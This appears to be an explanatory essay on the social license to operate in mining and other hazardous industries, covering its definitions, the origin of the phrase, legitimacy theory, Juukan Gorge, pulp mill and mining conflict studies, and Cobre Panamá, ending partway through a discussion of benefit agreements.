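# Social License to Operate: Public Acceptance of Hazardous Industries and the Comparison with AI Developers

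## What is a social license to operate, and how does it differ from a permit?

A social license to operate is the continuing acceptance of a company or project by the people it affects. No authority issues it, and the people who give it can withdraw it. Managers in mining, oil, forestry and chemicals took up the phrase in the 1990s to describe something their permits did not give them, the willingness of neighbors to let a mine or plant keep operating. *The Social Licence to Operate* reports that writers have since applied the phrase to fish farming, tourism, paper milling and banking. Its subtitle, "Activist Weapon, Industry Shield, Empty Buzzword, or Vital Ethical Tool?", gives four descriptions of the idea, each of which has defenders.

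Mining still supplies most of the cases because a mining company has to operate where the ore is and come to terms with the host community, the people who live there and bear the local effects. *Earning a Social Licence to Operate* (Joyce and Thomson, 2000), an article by two consultants on mining in Latin America, gave an early definition that later writers still cite. By this definition, a project has a social license when people see it as having "the approval, the broad acceptance of society to conduct its activities." That acceptance may come from many groups, but Joyce and Thomson held that it must begin with the local community.

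Nobody has settled the definition since. Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, found that some authors use the term to mean approval, some a set of demands that a company must meet, and some the process of engagement between the company and the community. One version treats the license as a right of Indigenous peoples and other affected groups to take part in decisions and to give free, prior and informed consent, meaning agreement sought without pressure, in advance and with full information. A company could satisfy the approval definition in a village that knows nothing of the risks it faces, but not the rights definition, because the villagers' consent would not be informed.

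### Five differences from a permit

A permit is one part of a company's legal license, which covers all the permits, laws and court rulings the company must comply with. Terms vary by country and industry, but the contrast with a social license holds in most places.

| | Permit | Social license |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | A government body acting under a statute | The people the project affects, beginning with the host community |
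| Grounds | Criteria in law, such as the results of an environmental assessment | Whether people think the company's conduct proper by their own norms |
| Duration | A stated term or the life of the project, subject to conditions | As long as the acceptance lasts |
| Record | A document with a holder, a date and conditions | None; observers infer it from what people say and do |
| Loss | Expiry, formal suspension or revocation, or a court ruling | A change of mind, with no hearing and no appeal |

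Joyce and Thomson held that a social license can come only from "the acceptance granted by your neighbors." Civil authorities and the legal system cannot supply one, and a company cannot produce its own through an internal process such as an audit of its practices. Stuart and colleagues point out that the word "license" suggests a single document that one community hands over and a company either holds or lacks. But most projects affect several groups with different norms, and each group's view can range from outright rejection to full trust.

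The exclusion of audits matters for safety cases, which are common in hazardous industries. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company that runs the system usually writes it, usually for a regulator. Some AI developers now publish arguments of this kind, but whether a safety case can persuade anyone beyond the regulator is an open question.

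People may reject a project that the law has approved. Joyce and Thomson noticed that challenges to mines in Latin America were multiplying even though governments there had spent the 1990s writing modern mining codes and environmental laws, much like those of rich countries. Part of their explanation concerns property. In most of the region, the state owns the minerals and someone else owns the surface. The state grants the right to mine, the company pays the surface owner a market price, and a company used to working "by the book" may think its obligations end there. But local people also expected a share of the wealth, and governments often had neither the means nor the will to send it back to them. Many communities also doubted that the government would enforce its own environmental code, so a legally valid permit did little to reassure them.

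Lawyers have a serious objection to the idea of a social license. *Canadian Experience with Social Licence to Operate* (2019) describes "no social licence" as a rallying cry against resource projects in Canada, and warns that the idea threatens the rule of law when people treat the result of a properly authorized legal process as invalid without one. The objection is strong where a company has gone through open hearings with rights of appeal, and opponents then invoke a license whose terms nobody can check. It is much weaker in the places Joyce and Thomson described, where residents had little part in the process and little reason to trust it. A social license also need not challenge the permit's legal validity. In CFJC Today's *How social licence came to dominate the pipeline debate in Canada*, Jim Cooney, the mining executive who popularized the phrase "social license", speaks of a "two-track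 approval process" and points out that a company with a permit but no local support can end up stuck in court and unable to start digging.

A company can show its permit to anyone who asks. No such record exists for a social license, so a company can only point to signs of one, such as a signed agreement, a favorable survey or an absence of protest at the mine gate. In *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, Vanclay (2026) points out that open protest shows that a company has no social license, but the absence of protest does not show that it has one. People may keep quiet because they are afraid, divided or badly informed. Vanclay concludes that companies should not declare that they hold a social license, and that researchers should treat it as a metaphor and not try to measure it, though many of his colleagues do measure it.

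### Legitimacy and its three kinds

On most accounts, the people affected by an organization grant or refuse it legitimacy, which is their belief that its conduct is proper by their norms. Most research on organizations follows the definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), which describes legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an organization does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the standards of "some socially constructed system of norms, values, beliefs, and definitions."

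Under this definition, legitimacy depends on what observers think of a company, so a company can lack it despite behaving well or keep it if its bad behavior stays secret. "Generalized" means that people form a standing view of the organization, which a single good or bad act may not change. Each group also judges by its own standard, so people in the capital may consider a mine legitimate while those in the valley where it operates do not.

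Suchman later co-wrote a review, *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), that dropped "desirable" from his wording and defined legitimacy as perceived appropriateness, since an organization can be appropriate without being admired. This definition suits mines rather well, because a town may think a mine has every right to be there and still dislike it. The review also separates organizations that people accept without thinking from those that somebody has examined and judged proper. Its example is an old food company, which shoppers take for granted and inspectors check. The inspectors' approval is less secure because they will inspect the company again. The review adds that the public often accepts an organization because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently vouched for it. A permit can therefore help to produce a social license, provided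 that people trust the agency that issued it.

Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest. A family that earns wages from a mine, or uses a clinic the mine paid for, has a reason to accept it. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgment that the conduct is right, regardless of personal gain, so someone who earns wages from a mine can still condemn it for bribing officials. Cognitive legitimacy rests on an activity making sense and seeming so natural that nobody thinks to question it. In a town that has mined for generations, residents may take a new shaft for granted.

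For *Managing Organizational Legitimacy of Public Private Joint Ventures*, Claasen (2011) interviewed 41 stakeholders of Namdeb, a diamond miner that De Beers and the government of Namibia own in equal shares, and its chief executive. She sorted 1,129 remarks into Suchman's three kinds of legitimacy, and 82 percent concerned moral legitimacy, 14 percent pragmatic and 4 percent cognitive. The most frequent moral issue, with 219 mentions, was the government's double role as the company's part owner and regulator. High profits leaving the country came next with 111, followed by secrecy and corruption. In the pragmatic remarks, people complained that local communities did not benefit and that the company had left some stakeholders out. The cognitive remarks concerned matters such as the destructive nature of mining and the fact that diamonds run out.

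The exact shares should be treated with some caution. Claasen counted the complaint about profits as moral, though a Namibian who wants some of the money spent at home clearly also stands to benefit. Counting all 111 mentions as pragmatic instead would still leave moral legitimacy at about 72 percent, so the ranking would not change. The cognitive figure is less reliable because interviewees seldom mention what they take for granted. Her respondents were also influential spokespeople rather than ordinary residents, and a company half owned by its regulator raises moral questions that a private mine might not.

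*The Link Between Responsibility and Legitimacy*, a journal article on the same case, reports that most remarks about moral legitimacy challenged the company despite its extensive social programs. Legitimacy gained in one area did not make up for failures in another, so a new clinic, for example, would not offset a suspicion of corruption. If this holds beyond Namibia, a company cannot earn a social license through local benefits alone.

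### Where the phrase came from

Mining was unpopular in the mid-1990s. A 1996 Roper poll in the United States ranked it last among 24 industries, behind tobacco. That same year, a tailings dam failed at a Philippine mine belonging to the Canadian gold company Placer Dome. Tailings are the ground rock and liquid left after a mill extracts the metal. Toxic mud poured into a river and buried a village. Owen and Kemp, in *Interlude*, describe an industry that slowly realized it could be thoroughly unpopular even while demand for its products stayed strong.

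Cooney, Placer Dome's director of international and public affairs, used the phrase "social license" at a World Bank meeting in Washington in March 1997. His job, according to the Canadian Mining Hall of Fame, was to assess and manage social and political risk in the countries where the company worked. According to *The social license to operate* (Thomson, 2019), Cooney argued that a mining company needed both a legal license from the government and the support of local communities, who could grant or withhold an unwritten license of their own. Without that second license, a project risked conflict, and delays or worse. The phrase came up again two months later at a World Bank meeting in Quito, where industry, civil society and communities all responded well to it. Since 2010, the consultancy Deloitte has included a section on social license every year in its survey of the issues facing mining.

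Vanclay has shown that neither Cooney nor Henson Moore was the first to use the phrase. For two decades many writers credited Cooney with inventing it, while others credited Moore, who used it in a paper-industry magazine in October 1996. Vanclay himself still credited Moore in August 2024, in IAIA's *Social Licence to Operate*, a reading list for the International Association for Impact Assessment. But Moore had written as if his readers already knew the phrase, and he told Vanclay in 2018 that he had not invented it. Vanclay searched theses, speeches and newspapers and found the full phrase used without explanation in three earlier sources: an American doctoral thesis on education, awarded in May 1996; a speech by a Shell director that June; and remarks by the head of National Australia Bank that August.

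People in the mining industry were also using the term before Cooney's meeting. In December 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the Australian company BHP, said that a company needed a "social licence," or broad community consent, to operate successfully. He was explaining what had gone wrong at Ok Tedi in Papua New Guinea, where sediment had built up along a river and landholders had sued BHP. "We talked to them, but we hadn't listened to them carefully enough," he said of the worst-affected group.

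The idea predates the phrase "social license to operate." Between 1993 and 1995 the Royal Society of Arts in London ran an inquiry, *Tomorrow's Company*, into what makes a business last. Its final report used "licence to operate" 14 times, without the word "social" and without a definition, but it is clear enough from context that the term meant public confidence that a company's conduct is legitimate. The report described companies as backward if they still believed that "the law adequately describes the public acceptability of business conduct." Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, wrote in 1993 that the license covered a company's relations with customers, employees, suppliers, investors, regulators and the community. Later writers divided it into legal, social and economic licenses that together put pressure on a company.

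Chemical companies were using similar language. In June 1993 the *Financial Times* reported that one aim of a community team at the British chemical company ICI was "to protect and develop licence to operate." A 1994 law journal article on the industry said that such a license might come from regulators, or from the public if it found the industry acceptable. Brad Gentry, who was among the first academics to use the full phrase, told Vanclay he seemed to recall it from chemical companies, and guessed that it was linked to Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety and environmental program.

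No one knows who coined the term, and probably no one ever will. Printed uses from 1996 rule out Cooney and Moore. Evidence of earlier use depends on memory. Goyder told Vanclay in 2025 that he had picked up the idea in 1992 from Bob Malpas, a former managing director of BP, who had said it was current in the extractive industries. Malpas has since died, so he cannot confirm this. All this evidence suggests that the term came from managers and executives, and Cooney (2017), in *Reflections on the 20th anniversary of the term 'social licence'*, agrees that an expression now popular with opponents of mines began inside the industry. Managers did not always know what they meant by it. When a new chief executive at the Canadian forestry company MacMillan Bloedel asked for a better "social licence" in 1997, his staff could not find a definition, so they wrote their own: "meeting social expectations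 beyond the law."

### Juukan Gorge

In 2020, Rio Tinto, one of the world's largest mining companies, found out how far the law and social expectations can diverge. Its blasting at Juukan Gorge, in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, devastated two rock shelters that people had used as long as 46,000 years ago. The gorge is on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura (PKKP) peoples. The blast took place on 24 May as part of the extension of the Brockman 4 iron ore mine, according to *Never Again* (2020), the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia's interim report for an inquiry that the Australian Senate ordered that June.

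Rio Tinto had a legal license to destroy the site. In 2013 it obtained a minister's consent under Western Australia's Aboriginal Heritage Act of 1972, which gave the traditional owners no right of appeal. Lauren Butterly's analysis for the Environmental Defenders Office, an Australian legal center, quotes the inquiry's finding that the state's heritage laws "played a critical role in the destruction of the shelters." The committee also concluded that the owners had not received enough support from the state and federal governments, native title law, or even their own lawyers, according to Mining.com's *Rio Tinto should pay for sacred caves blast*. The PKKP have maintained that they did not know beforehand that the caves would be destroyed, according to JURIST's *Australia to design new legislative framework to protect Aboriginal and Torres Strait* (2021). Scoop's *Irresponsible Happenings*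 reports that iron ore worth 135 million Australian dollars was at stake for the company.

The consent did little to protect Rio Tinto from what followed. The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice* reports that the public was appalled that a company could lawfully do such a thing, and that the outcry at home and abroad led to the inquiry. The committee called the company's role "inexcusable." SBS reported that the committee asked Rio Tinto to negotiate compensation with the PKKP, restore the site and accept a permanent moratorium on mining in the area. In September 2020, under pressure from investors, the company announced that its chief executive, Jean-Sébastien Jacques, and two other senior executives would leave. None of this required anyone to show that Rio Tinto had broken the terms of its consent. Conventus Law (2021), a legal news service, advised other companies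 to mind "the gap between community expectations and current laws."

The social license did not protect the PKKP's heritage. They could not stop the blast, and pressure from journalists, senators and shareholders brought penalties only after the shelters were gone. The October 2021 release for the Australian House of Representatives' *A Way Forward* (2021) called Juukan Gorge an extreme example of a destruction of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander heritage that "continues to happen in this country." Few of the other sites have made international news, so communities cannot count on similar penalties when their heritage is destroyed.

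## Why do firms obey a license that no authority issues?

A company that breaches its permit risks an inspection, a fine or a court case. The neighbors who give or refuse a social license cannot fine a company, yet companies spend money to satisfy them, sometimes on things no law requires. In *Social Licence and Environmental Protection*, Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) studied 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand to find out why. They found that neighbors and activists get many of their results through regulators, courts, customers and investors, who can hurt a company directly.

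The study describes a company as holding a legal, a social and an economic license. The economic license covers what investors, lenders and customers demand, above all a profit. Most earlier research treated law, markets and public opinion as separate forces acting on a company. The three researchers came to doubt this during their fieldwork at the mills, where each force drew much of its strength from the others.

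All 14 mills used the same technology to make bleached paper pulp, which made their pollution easier to compare. Seven were in the United States, four in British Columbia and three in Australia and New Zealand. The team held about 70 interviews, with environmental managers at every mill and usually with mill managers, corporate officials and regulators too. They interviewed activists for only six of the mills, so most of the evidence on social pressure comes from managers, who had some interest in presenting themselves as good neighbors. The sample was not random, since the team picked three mills for their excellent reputations and two for average or poor ones.

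The pulp industry looked like a hard test of whether firms obey a social license, because profits were unreliable and customers seldom paid extra for cleaner pulp. But it was an easy test in another way, because pulp mills smell and cannot move away from their neighbors, and environmentalists had been watching the industry for years.

### From a bad smell to a stricter permit

Some of the pressure worked through reputation alone. One manager compared goodwill to a bank balance that a company can draw on when there is trouble, and admitted that his own mill's account was empty or overdrawn. Residents opposed the mill's plans for a waste dump, so it faced the much higher cost of sending its waste by barge to a distant site. Another company was so well liked locally that when Greenpeace considered a campaign against it, local people reacted with hostility to the idea and the group moved on to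 easier targets.

Smell produced the clearest case of spending beyond what the law requires. One mill used to receive 300 to 350 odor complaints a year. It installed a $13 million control system, and had received about 50 complaints that year by the time of the interview. Officials at the mill said that no law required the system and that the aim was "to pacify the community." Managers at several other mills told similar stories. But social pressure does not always lead firms to spend money where the harm is greatest. At a mill beside a busy highway, the big issue was a plume that was 99.5 percent water. A manager there knew that condensers to reduce the plume would bring no economic benefit, but thought they would protect the mill's "business licence."

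Complaints also strengthen the enforcement of existing rules. Regulators tend to rank odor low because it does little measurable damage to health or wildlife. But an Australian mill had pleaded guilty three or four times, always over odor. The regulator appeared to prosecute only when enough people had complained about an incident, so neighbors in effect helped decide which breaches went to court.

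Mills that fear this kind of attention have a reason to stay well inside their permits. In 1998 and 1999, nine American and Canadian mills discharged on average about 37 percent of the water pollutants that their permits allowed. That figure combines biological oxygen demand (the oxygen that waste uses up as it decomposes), which averaged 38 percent of the limit, and suspended solids, which averaged 36 percent. Oxygen demand ranged widely, from 18 to 85 percent of the limit. Part of the gap is ordinary caution, since treatment equipment breaks down and a mill with room to spare can have a bad week without breaking the law. Generous permits would also produce a low percentage. The 37 percent average is good evidence that the mills did more than the law required, but we can't tell from it whether their neighbors were the reason.

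Pressure can also change the rules. In 1988 scientists found dioxins in shellfish near pulp mills in British Columbia. Dioxins are extremely toxic compounds that form when mills bleach pulp with chlorine. Greenpeace campaigned, consumers grew worried, and new regulations the next year tightened limits on other pollutants and raised fines. A 1991 rule then required mills to eliminate chlorinated organic compounds, the family that includes dioxins, from their discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace continued its campaign. It organized a boycott of chlorine-bleached paper in Germany, and at a European port its members painted a 100-meter-long slogan on the hull of a ship carrying Canadian pulp and lumber.

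Law in turn gives communities more power over firms. In New Zealand, the Resource Management Act gave individuals the right to challenge a mill's permit conditions, and a challenge could delay a new project for years. One mill received 169 submissions in 1994–95, and 32 people spoke at the hearings. Managers there had a strong incentive to listen to the community before they applied for a permit. Disclosure rules also help. British Columbia published a scorecard of its mills' environmental records, and one manager found it effective because the public was harder to satisfy than the agencies. In California, the Surfrider Foundation, an environmental group, sued Louisiana Pacific in 1989 over illegal discharges from a pulp mill. The federal Environmental Protection Agency joined the suit, and in a 1991 settlement the company agreed to install the first totally chlorine-free bleaching system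 of its kind in the United States.

A company in good standing can use the same connections. The government would not approve one mill's plan to start cleaning up a contaminated site. Environmental groups took the company's side and got the regulators to negotiate, which the manager said saved millions of dollars. Another mill disliked a dioxin limit that every other pulp company in the state appealed, but it accepted the limit because an appeal would have looked bad to residents who already suspected a secret deal with the government.

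### How much of the cleanup came from social pressure?

*Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) cites government data showing that chlorinated discharges per ton of pulp fell 83 percent between 1990 and 1999 across all 22 pulp mills in British Columbia. Mills of the type in the study released between 0.6 and 6 kilograms per ton in 1991. By 1998 the range was 0.2 to about 0.7 kilograms, so the worst mill was nearly as clean as the best had been in 1991.

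Greenpeace was not solely responsible for this. From 1991 a legal order required the mills to eliminate the compounds, and some European customers wanted chlorine-free pulp. American mills had no such order and made smaller cuts, but far fewer of them exported to Europe, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the order from that of customer demand. Activists had also helped bring about both the order and the demand, which makes it even harder to tell how much each cause contributed.

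Gunningham and colleagues could not measure social pressure on a common scale, because activists wanted different things from different mills and managers reshaped those demands as they responded to them. The researchers had figures for pollution but only people's accounts of the pressure. With such evidence, it is easy to infer from a mill's low pollution that its neighbors must have been demanding.

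The researchers' best answer to this problem is a comparison of two mills in the same American state, under the same laws and the same agencies. The cleaner mill stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in view of downtown offices and close to several active environmental groups, while the dirtier one was the main employer in a small company town, miles from any large city. The dirtier mill also appeared to have more money, so a lack of money does not explain its record. The comparison is fairly persuasive, but the mills may have differed in other ways, and the researchers themselves thought that managers' attitudes mattered a great deal.

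Kagan and colleagues attribute the large improvements over three decades, and the narrower gap between the best and worst mills, to tighter regulation and growing political pressure. Local pressure and management style help to explain the differences that remained. In a later article, they wrote more bluntly that, with few exceptions, the mills made very expensive improvements only when a demanding rule was in force or on its way. Once the mills had started, they often did more than the rule required. On this evidence, a social license alone can get a mill to install a $13 million odor system, but a complete change in how it bleaches its pulp usually requires a law.

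### Four conditions, and an industry that fails them

Gunningham and colleagues discuss why pressure was weak at some mills. In their account, pressure depends on four conditions: people can detect the harm, they can organize around a demand, officials respond to them, and someone can penalize the company.

Residents can smell a pulp mill but need laboratory tests to detect its dioxin, and the test results alarmed people only because dioxin was already notorious. Organizing is harder in poor or divided communities, where residents may not agree on what the harm is or what they want done about it. Some may not want to complain, and in places with few other jobs the odor may be "the smell of money," an instance of what Suchman called pragmatic legitimacy. Officials may also side with the company. At an asbestos mine that Gunningham had studied earlier, regulators warned the company before inspections,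 and both ignored complaints about dust far above the legal limit.

Activists' ability to put pressure on a firm depends partly on its product. They could threaten the sales of mills that used chlorine because diapers and coffee filters contained dioxin. A boycott is harder to organize when the harm stays near the factory. One Canadian mill left unsightly effluent drying on a riverbank and ignored a local group that objected, confident that nobody there could do it much damage.

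Small trucking firms meet almost none of these conditions. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham (2009), in *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough*, interviewed officials at 16 small and medium-sized companies in California and Texas in 2006. California's air regulator estimated that diesel trucks caused 4,500 excess deaths a year in that state alone, but a resident with asthma cannot tell whose truck made it worse. No community or environmental group had ever singled out any of the 16 firms. People complained to them about noise and stones that broke windshields rather than pollution, but this hardly means they accepted the pollution.

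Officials were also slow to act. A new truck could cost $150,000, and a rapid ban on old ones would have ruined small businesses in almost every congressional district, so the federal government let the old trucks stay on the road. Emissions still varied more than twentyfold among the 16 firms, but for commercial reasons. Long-haul companies bought newer, cleaner trucks because a breakdown far from home is expensive. Every firm bought the cheapest diesel the law allowed. One trucker could not afford a $6,000 power unit that would let him turn off his engine while parked, even though he had worked out that it would pay for itself in 18 months.

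The ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach were an exception. Hundreds of old trucks sat idling there, and protesters directed their anger at the ports rather than the truckers. Port officials realized that environmental groups would block any expansion until the ports dealt with the exhaust, and in October 2008 they banned trucks from 1989 or earlier. Like a pulp mill, a port is large, stays in one place and needs permission to grow. Even so, the ban came about 20 years after serious pressure began in the late 1980s.

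The trucking study is better evidence about when pressure arises than about how small firms respond to it, because none of the 16 firms had faced a picket line. Thornton and colleagues think truckers might well work harder to cut emissions if protesters regularly picketed their terminals and the news covered the health effects, though some would still lack the money.

Large companies can run short of money too. In the late 1980s, when pulp prices were high, the American paper company Champion began a $1 billion program of environmental improvements, partly to get ahead of future rules and partly to make peace with hostile neighbors downstream. It spent $330 million on one mill in Canton, North Carolina, about 25 times the price of the odor system. The mill's chlorinated discharges fell to 0.1 kilograms per ton, far below the limit the law later set. Then pulp prices dropped, and the mill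 had much larger capital costs than its competitors. Champion sold the mill in 1999 to its employees and managers and a New York investment fund.

Champion had neighbors who could see the harm and make trouble over it, and the company responded generously. The four conditions can explain why pressure reaches a company, but how much the company can afford to do about it depends on the economic license. The upgrade was not the only cause of the Canton mill's difficulties, since falling prices would have hurt it anyway, but other mills still drew a lesson from them. A Canadian firm that invested early in chlorine-free pulp also lost money when the higher prices it expected never came, and it replaced its managing director. Gunningham and colleagues found that investors would support very costly measures of this kind only if the measures paid for themselves or regulation made competitors spend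 the money too.

### What a conflict costs a mine

Opponents of a mine can often impose costs on the company by blocking a road, without any help from customers. In *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs*, Franks, Davis and colleagues (2014) tried to measure these costs. They analyzed 50 conflicts between mining companies and communities, using published information and field experience. They also held 45 confidential interviews, mostly with people from mining, oil and gas companies, and did fieldwork in Peru.

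Protesters set up a blockade in 25 of the 50 cases. At least one person died in 21, someone damaged private property in 17, and the company suspended or abandoned the project in 15. The team chose cases that had dragged on or escalated and that had enough published information to study, so the 15 projects don't show how often opposition stops a mine. The sample also seems to overrepresent violent conflicts. At least one person died in 42 percent of its cases, whereas *Environmental conflicts and defenders*, which covers 2,743 environmental disputes of all kinds around the world, finds killings of environmental defenders in 13 percent. Such killings are a narrower category than deaths of any kind, but the gap is large.

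*Costs of Company-Community Conflict in the Extractive Sector* (Davis and Franks, 2014) gives a longer account of the interviews. The most frequent cost came from delay, and the amount depended on what the conflict had stopped.

| What the conflict held up | Cost reported in interviews | Equivalent per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early exploration for minerals | About $10,000 a day | $70,000 |
| Supply route to an energy project in the Middle East | $20,000 a day | $140,000 |
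| Advanced exploration, with drilling | Up to $50,000 a day | Up to $350,000 |
| An operation that lost a few key power lines | $750,000 a day | $5.25 million |
| Construction of one mine | $2 million a day | $14 million |
| Production at a mine costing $3–5 billion to build | About $20 million a week | $20 million |

At the last figure, $20 million a week, a six-month delay at a large mine would cost $520 million, or between 10 and 17 percent of what the mine cost to build. At the $2 million a day that another interviewee gave for construction, the same delay would cost about $364 million.

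Several interviewees gave the $20 million figure independently of the published accounts, and the researchers checked it against the finances of a Latin American mine. A nine-month delay in building that mine in 2010 added $750 million to its costs, or about $19 million a week. This gives the figure some support, but the two amounts aren't directly comparable. The $750 million is extra spending, while the $20 million is a loss of net present value, which counts income as worth less the later it arrives.

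The interview figure may be high for a typical mine of this size, based on a rough calculation. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, delaying all of a mine's income by six months lowers its present value by a little under 5 percent. To lose $520 million this way, the mine would need future income worth about $11 billion today, which is a lot for a project that cost $3–5 billion. Paying idle crews and contractors could account for part of the gap. Davis and Franks attribute the cost largely to lost sales, but some interviewees may also have counted postponed sales as lost ones, since the ore stays in the ground during a blockade and can be sold later.

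One interviewee warned that it is "very easy to come up with numbers in the very high millions" by adding guesses about reputation to real production losses. Another pointed out that project budgets grow for many reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of an overrun comes from conflict. Community relations staff also have a motive to give large figures, because these get senior managers' attention. Three of the study's six authors had done paid work for mining and oil companies, as well as for governments and civil society groups, though they took no outside funding from companies for this research. The $20 million figure is best read only as an order of magnitude. Half a year of conflict at a very large mine probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

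A cost can change a company's behavior only if its managers know about it. Most of the companies did not add up what conflicts cost them, and the losses were absorbed into the operating budgets of individual sites. Staff time was the item they overlooked most. One company assumed that a site manager would spend 5 percent of the working week on such problems, but in one Asia-Pacific country the figure was actually 35 to 50 percent. Another company added up the costs of delay and extra capital spending at its main projects. It found more than $6 billion in costs over two years from "non-technical" risks, which included permit delays and politics as well as conflict. That total excluded staff time and lost opportunities. The company's board then took notice, and community relations staff got more support.

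Knowing the cost of conflict does not always lead a company to treat people better. At least one project added a 50 percent margin to its construction budget to cover delays from community conflict. Franks and colleagues warn that companies may become skilled at budgeting for conflict without addressing its causes. Their figures also omit communities' losses, including deaths.

The largest losses came from projects that never went ahead, and the threat of losing a whole project can justify much larger concessions than the threat of a delay. In southern Peru, farmers feared that Anglo American's planned Quellaveco copper mine would take their water and permanently change the course of a river. After long talks, the company agreed to find water elsewhere and to restore the river when mining ended. The project's estimated cost rose from $3.3 billion to $5 billion. That increase is more than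 three times the cost of a six-month delay at $20 million a week, so delay alone would not explain why the company accepted it.

### Two refusals: Esquel and Cobre Panamá

Among the 50 cases, the projects that companies suspended or abandoned were disproportionately at the feasibility or construction stage. At those stages, a company has spent less, and neither it nor the government depends on the income yet. Comparing Esquel, a mine stopped before construction, with Cobre Panamá, a mine stopped after production had begun, shows how much the timing matters.

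Esquel is a town in Argentine Patagonia where a company planned to mine gold. *Conflict with communities a big cost* (2014), a University of Queensland release about the research, identifies the use of cyanide as the main public objection. In a 2003 vote, 81 percent opposed the mine. Almost three years later, in February 2006, the developers wrote down $379 million in assets and gave up plans to develop reserves worth $1.33 billion. The $1.33 billion is presumably the value of the gold before mining costs, so the lost profit would have been smaller. It helped the townspeople that no mine was running yet. They only had to keep things as they were, and no miners would lose their jobs if they succeeded.

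Cobre Panamá was already a working mine, producing about 1 percent of the world's copper when it stopped in 2023, according to Newsroom Panama's *Sources Say that the Panama Government will Recommend a Copper Mine Restart* (2026). Late that year, Panamanians held mass protests against the contract between the state and the mine's Canadian owner, First Quantum Minerals. The Supreme Court then ruled the contract unconstitutional, and the mine has been idle since, as La Estrella de Panamá's *First Quantum prepararía el terreno para reactivar Cobre Panamá* (2026) reports. The company thus lost its legal license as well as its social one, through a ruling with legal force that no protest or local vote could match.

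This refusal may not last, even though the country's highest court backed it. A closed mine of this size is expensive to clean up, and a government that shuts one may have to pay. *Panama panel backs path to Cobre Panama restart* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a committee of ministers recommended negotiating a restart so that the mine could fund its own orderly closure. The proposal included a partnership between the state and First Quantum. Any deal would have to comply with the court's ruling and end the pending arbitration disputes, according to *Cobre Panamá volvería a producir* (Hernández, 2026).

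*Panama Opens Talks on Copper Mine's Future* (Santos, 2026) reports that President José Raúl Mulino opened formal talks on 16 November 2026 and set five conditions for a deal. First Quantum responded that any new agreement must respect Panama's sovereignty, constitution and laws (Newsroom Panama, *The Cobre Panamá Mine*, 2026). In early December the mine was still shut, but La Estrella de Panamá cited a Reuters report that the company was preparing to restart it in the first half of 2027. A new contract could restore First Quantum's legal license, but the company would still need acceptance from the public, which protested in the streets over the last contract.

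## How do firms try to earn a social license, and can it be measured?

First Quantum has no statute to follow in winning over the Panamanians who protested against its contract. In 2011 two mining consultants, Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier, offered companies in this position an influential guide, which describes the social license as a pyramid with four levels. People reject a project at the lowest level, accept it at the second, approve of it at the third, and at the top feel a sense of co-ownership, treating its success as partly their own. A company must earn legitimacy from the people it affects to reach acceptance, then credibility to reach approval, and trust to reach co-ownership.

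### The pyramid, step by step

Legitimacy separates rejection from acceptance. A company earns it by following local norms, which the two consultants call the "rules of the game." Suppose a company wants to explore for copper upstream of a village where custom requires strangers to speak to the village assembly before they walk on the land. A geologist who walks on the land first breaks that rule, even with a valid permit. The company has to learn who speaks for the village and what the villagers expect of visitors. If it meets those expectations, the villagers may tolerate the drilling, even if they don't like it.

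A company moves from acceptance to approval by gaining credibility. It formally negotiates an agreement with the villagers on what each side will do. For example, it might promise to hire 30 local people and to truck in water if the stream runs low. The villagers can check whether it keeps these promises, and the company gains credibility by keeping them on time.

In the model, trust separates approval from co-ownership. Trust here means a willingness to risk loss through someone else's actions. Companies build it through joint work and shared experience, and they have to accept some of that risk themselves. In the invented village, people might let the company manage the reservoir they drink from, and the company might let a village committee switch off its pumps.

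People do seem to distinguish acceptance from approval. Residents answer differently when a survey asks whether they would accept an energy project than when it asks whether they would support it. The order of the steps is less certain. Thomson and Boutilier developed the pyramid from the history of one mine over 15 years, and other places may not follow the same path. People could trust a company they have known for decades and still reject its plan for a second pit. The top of the pyramid is the company's ideal, but not everyone shares it. Neighbors of a hazardous plant may be wise to stop at wary acceptance, and critics regard the whole model as a tool for managing the neighbors.

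### Four tools and how they fail

Companies often begin by offering money. Thomson (2013), in *Lessons Learned from Measuring and Monitoring the Social License to Operate*, warned the mining industry that nobody gets a social license by "simply paying a fee." Firms usually try to earn one through early consultation, negotiated benefit agreements, complaint procedures and monitoring they share with residents.

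Consultation is most useful before engineers have settled the design, because a company can still move a road or find another source of water. Anglo American did this at Quellaveco, at great expense. If the company holds its first meeting after ordering the equipment, residents can comment on the plan but can't change much of it. Companies can also overlook the people who matter most. At Ok Tedi, BHP overlooked the group worst affected by sediment, a mistake that counting meetings would not have revealed.

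A benefit agreement is a contract in which a company promises a community a share of the gains from a project and some protection from its harms. Canadian mining companies sign many of these agreements with Indigenous groups. A typical agreement covers preferential hiring, training, contracts for local businesses, environmental monitoring and the protection of places such as burial sites. Payments may be fixed, such as a sum each year or when construction starts, or vary with output, as royalties do. Royalties rise when the mine has a good year, but unlike fixed payments they also fall in a bad one, and they give community leaders a financial reason to want more production.

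In Nunavut, in Arctic Canada, a land claims agreement requires a company to sign a benefit agreement with Inuit before it starts a major project on Inuit-owned land. Because the benefit agreement is part of the company's legal license, a signature may show only that the company met a legal requirement. Inuit may also have signed because they expected the project to go ahead anyway.

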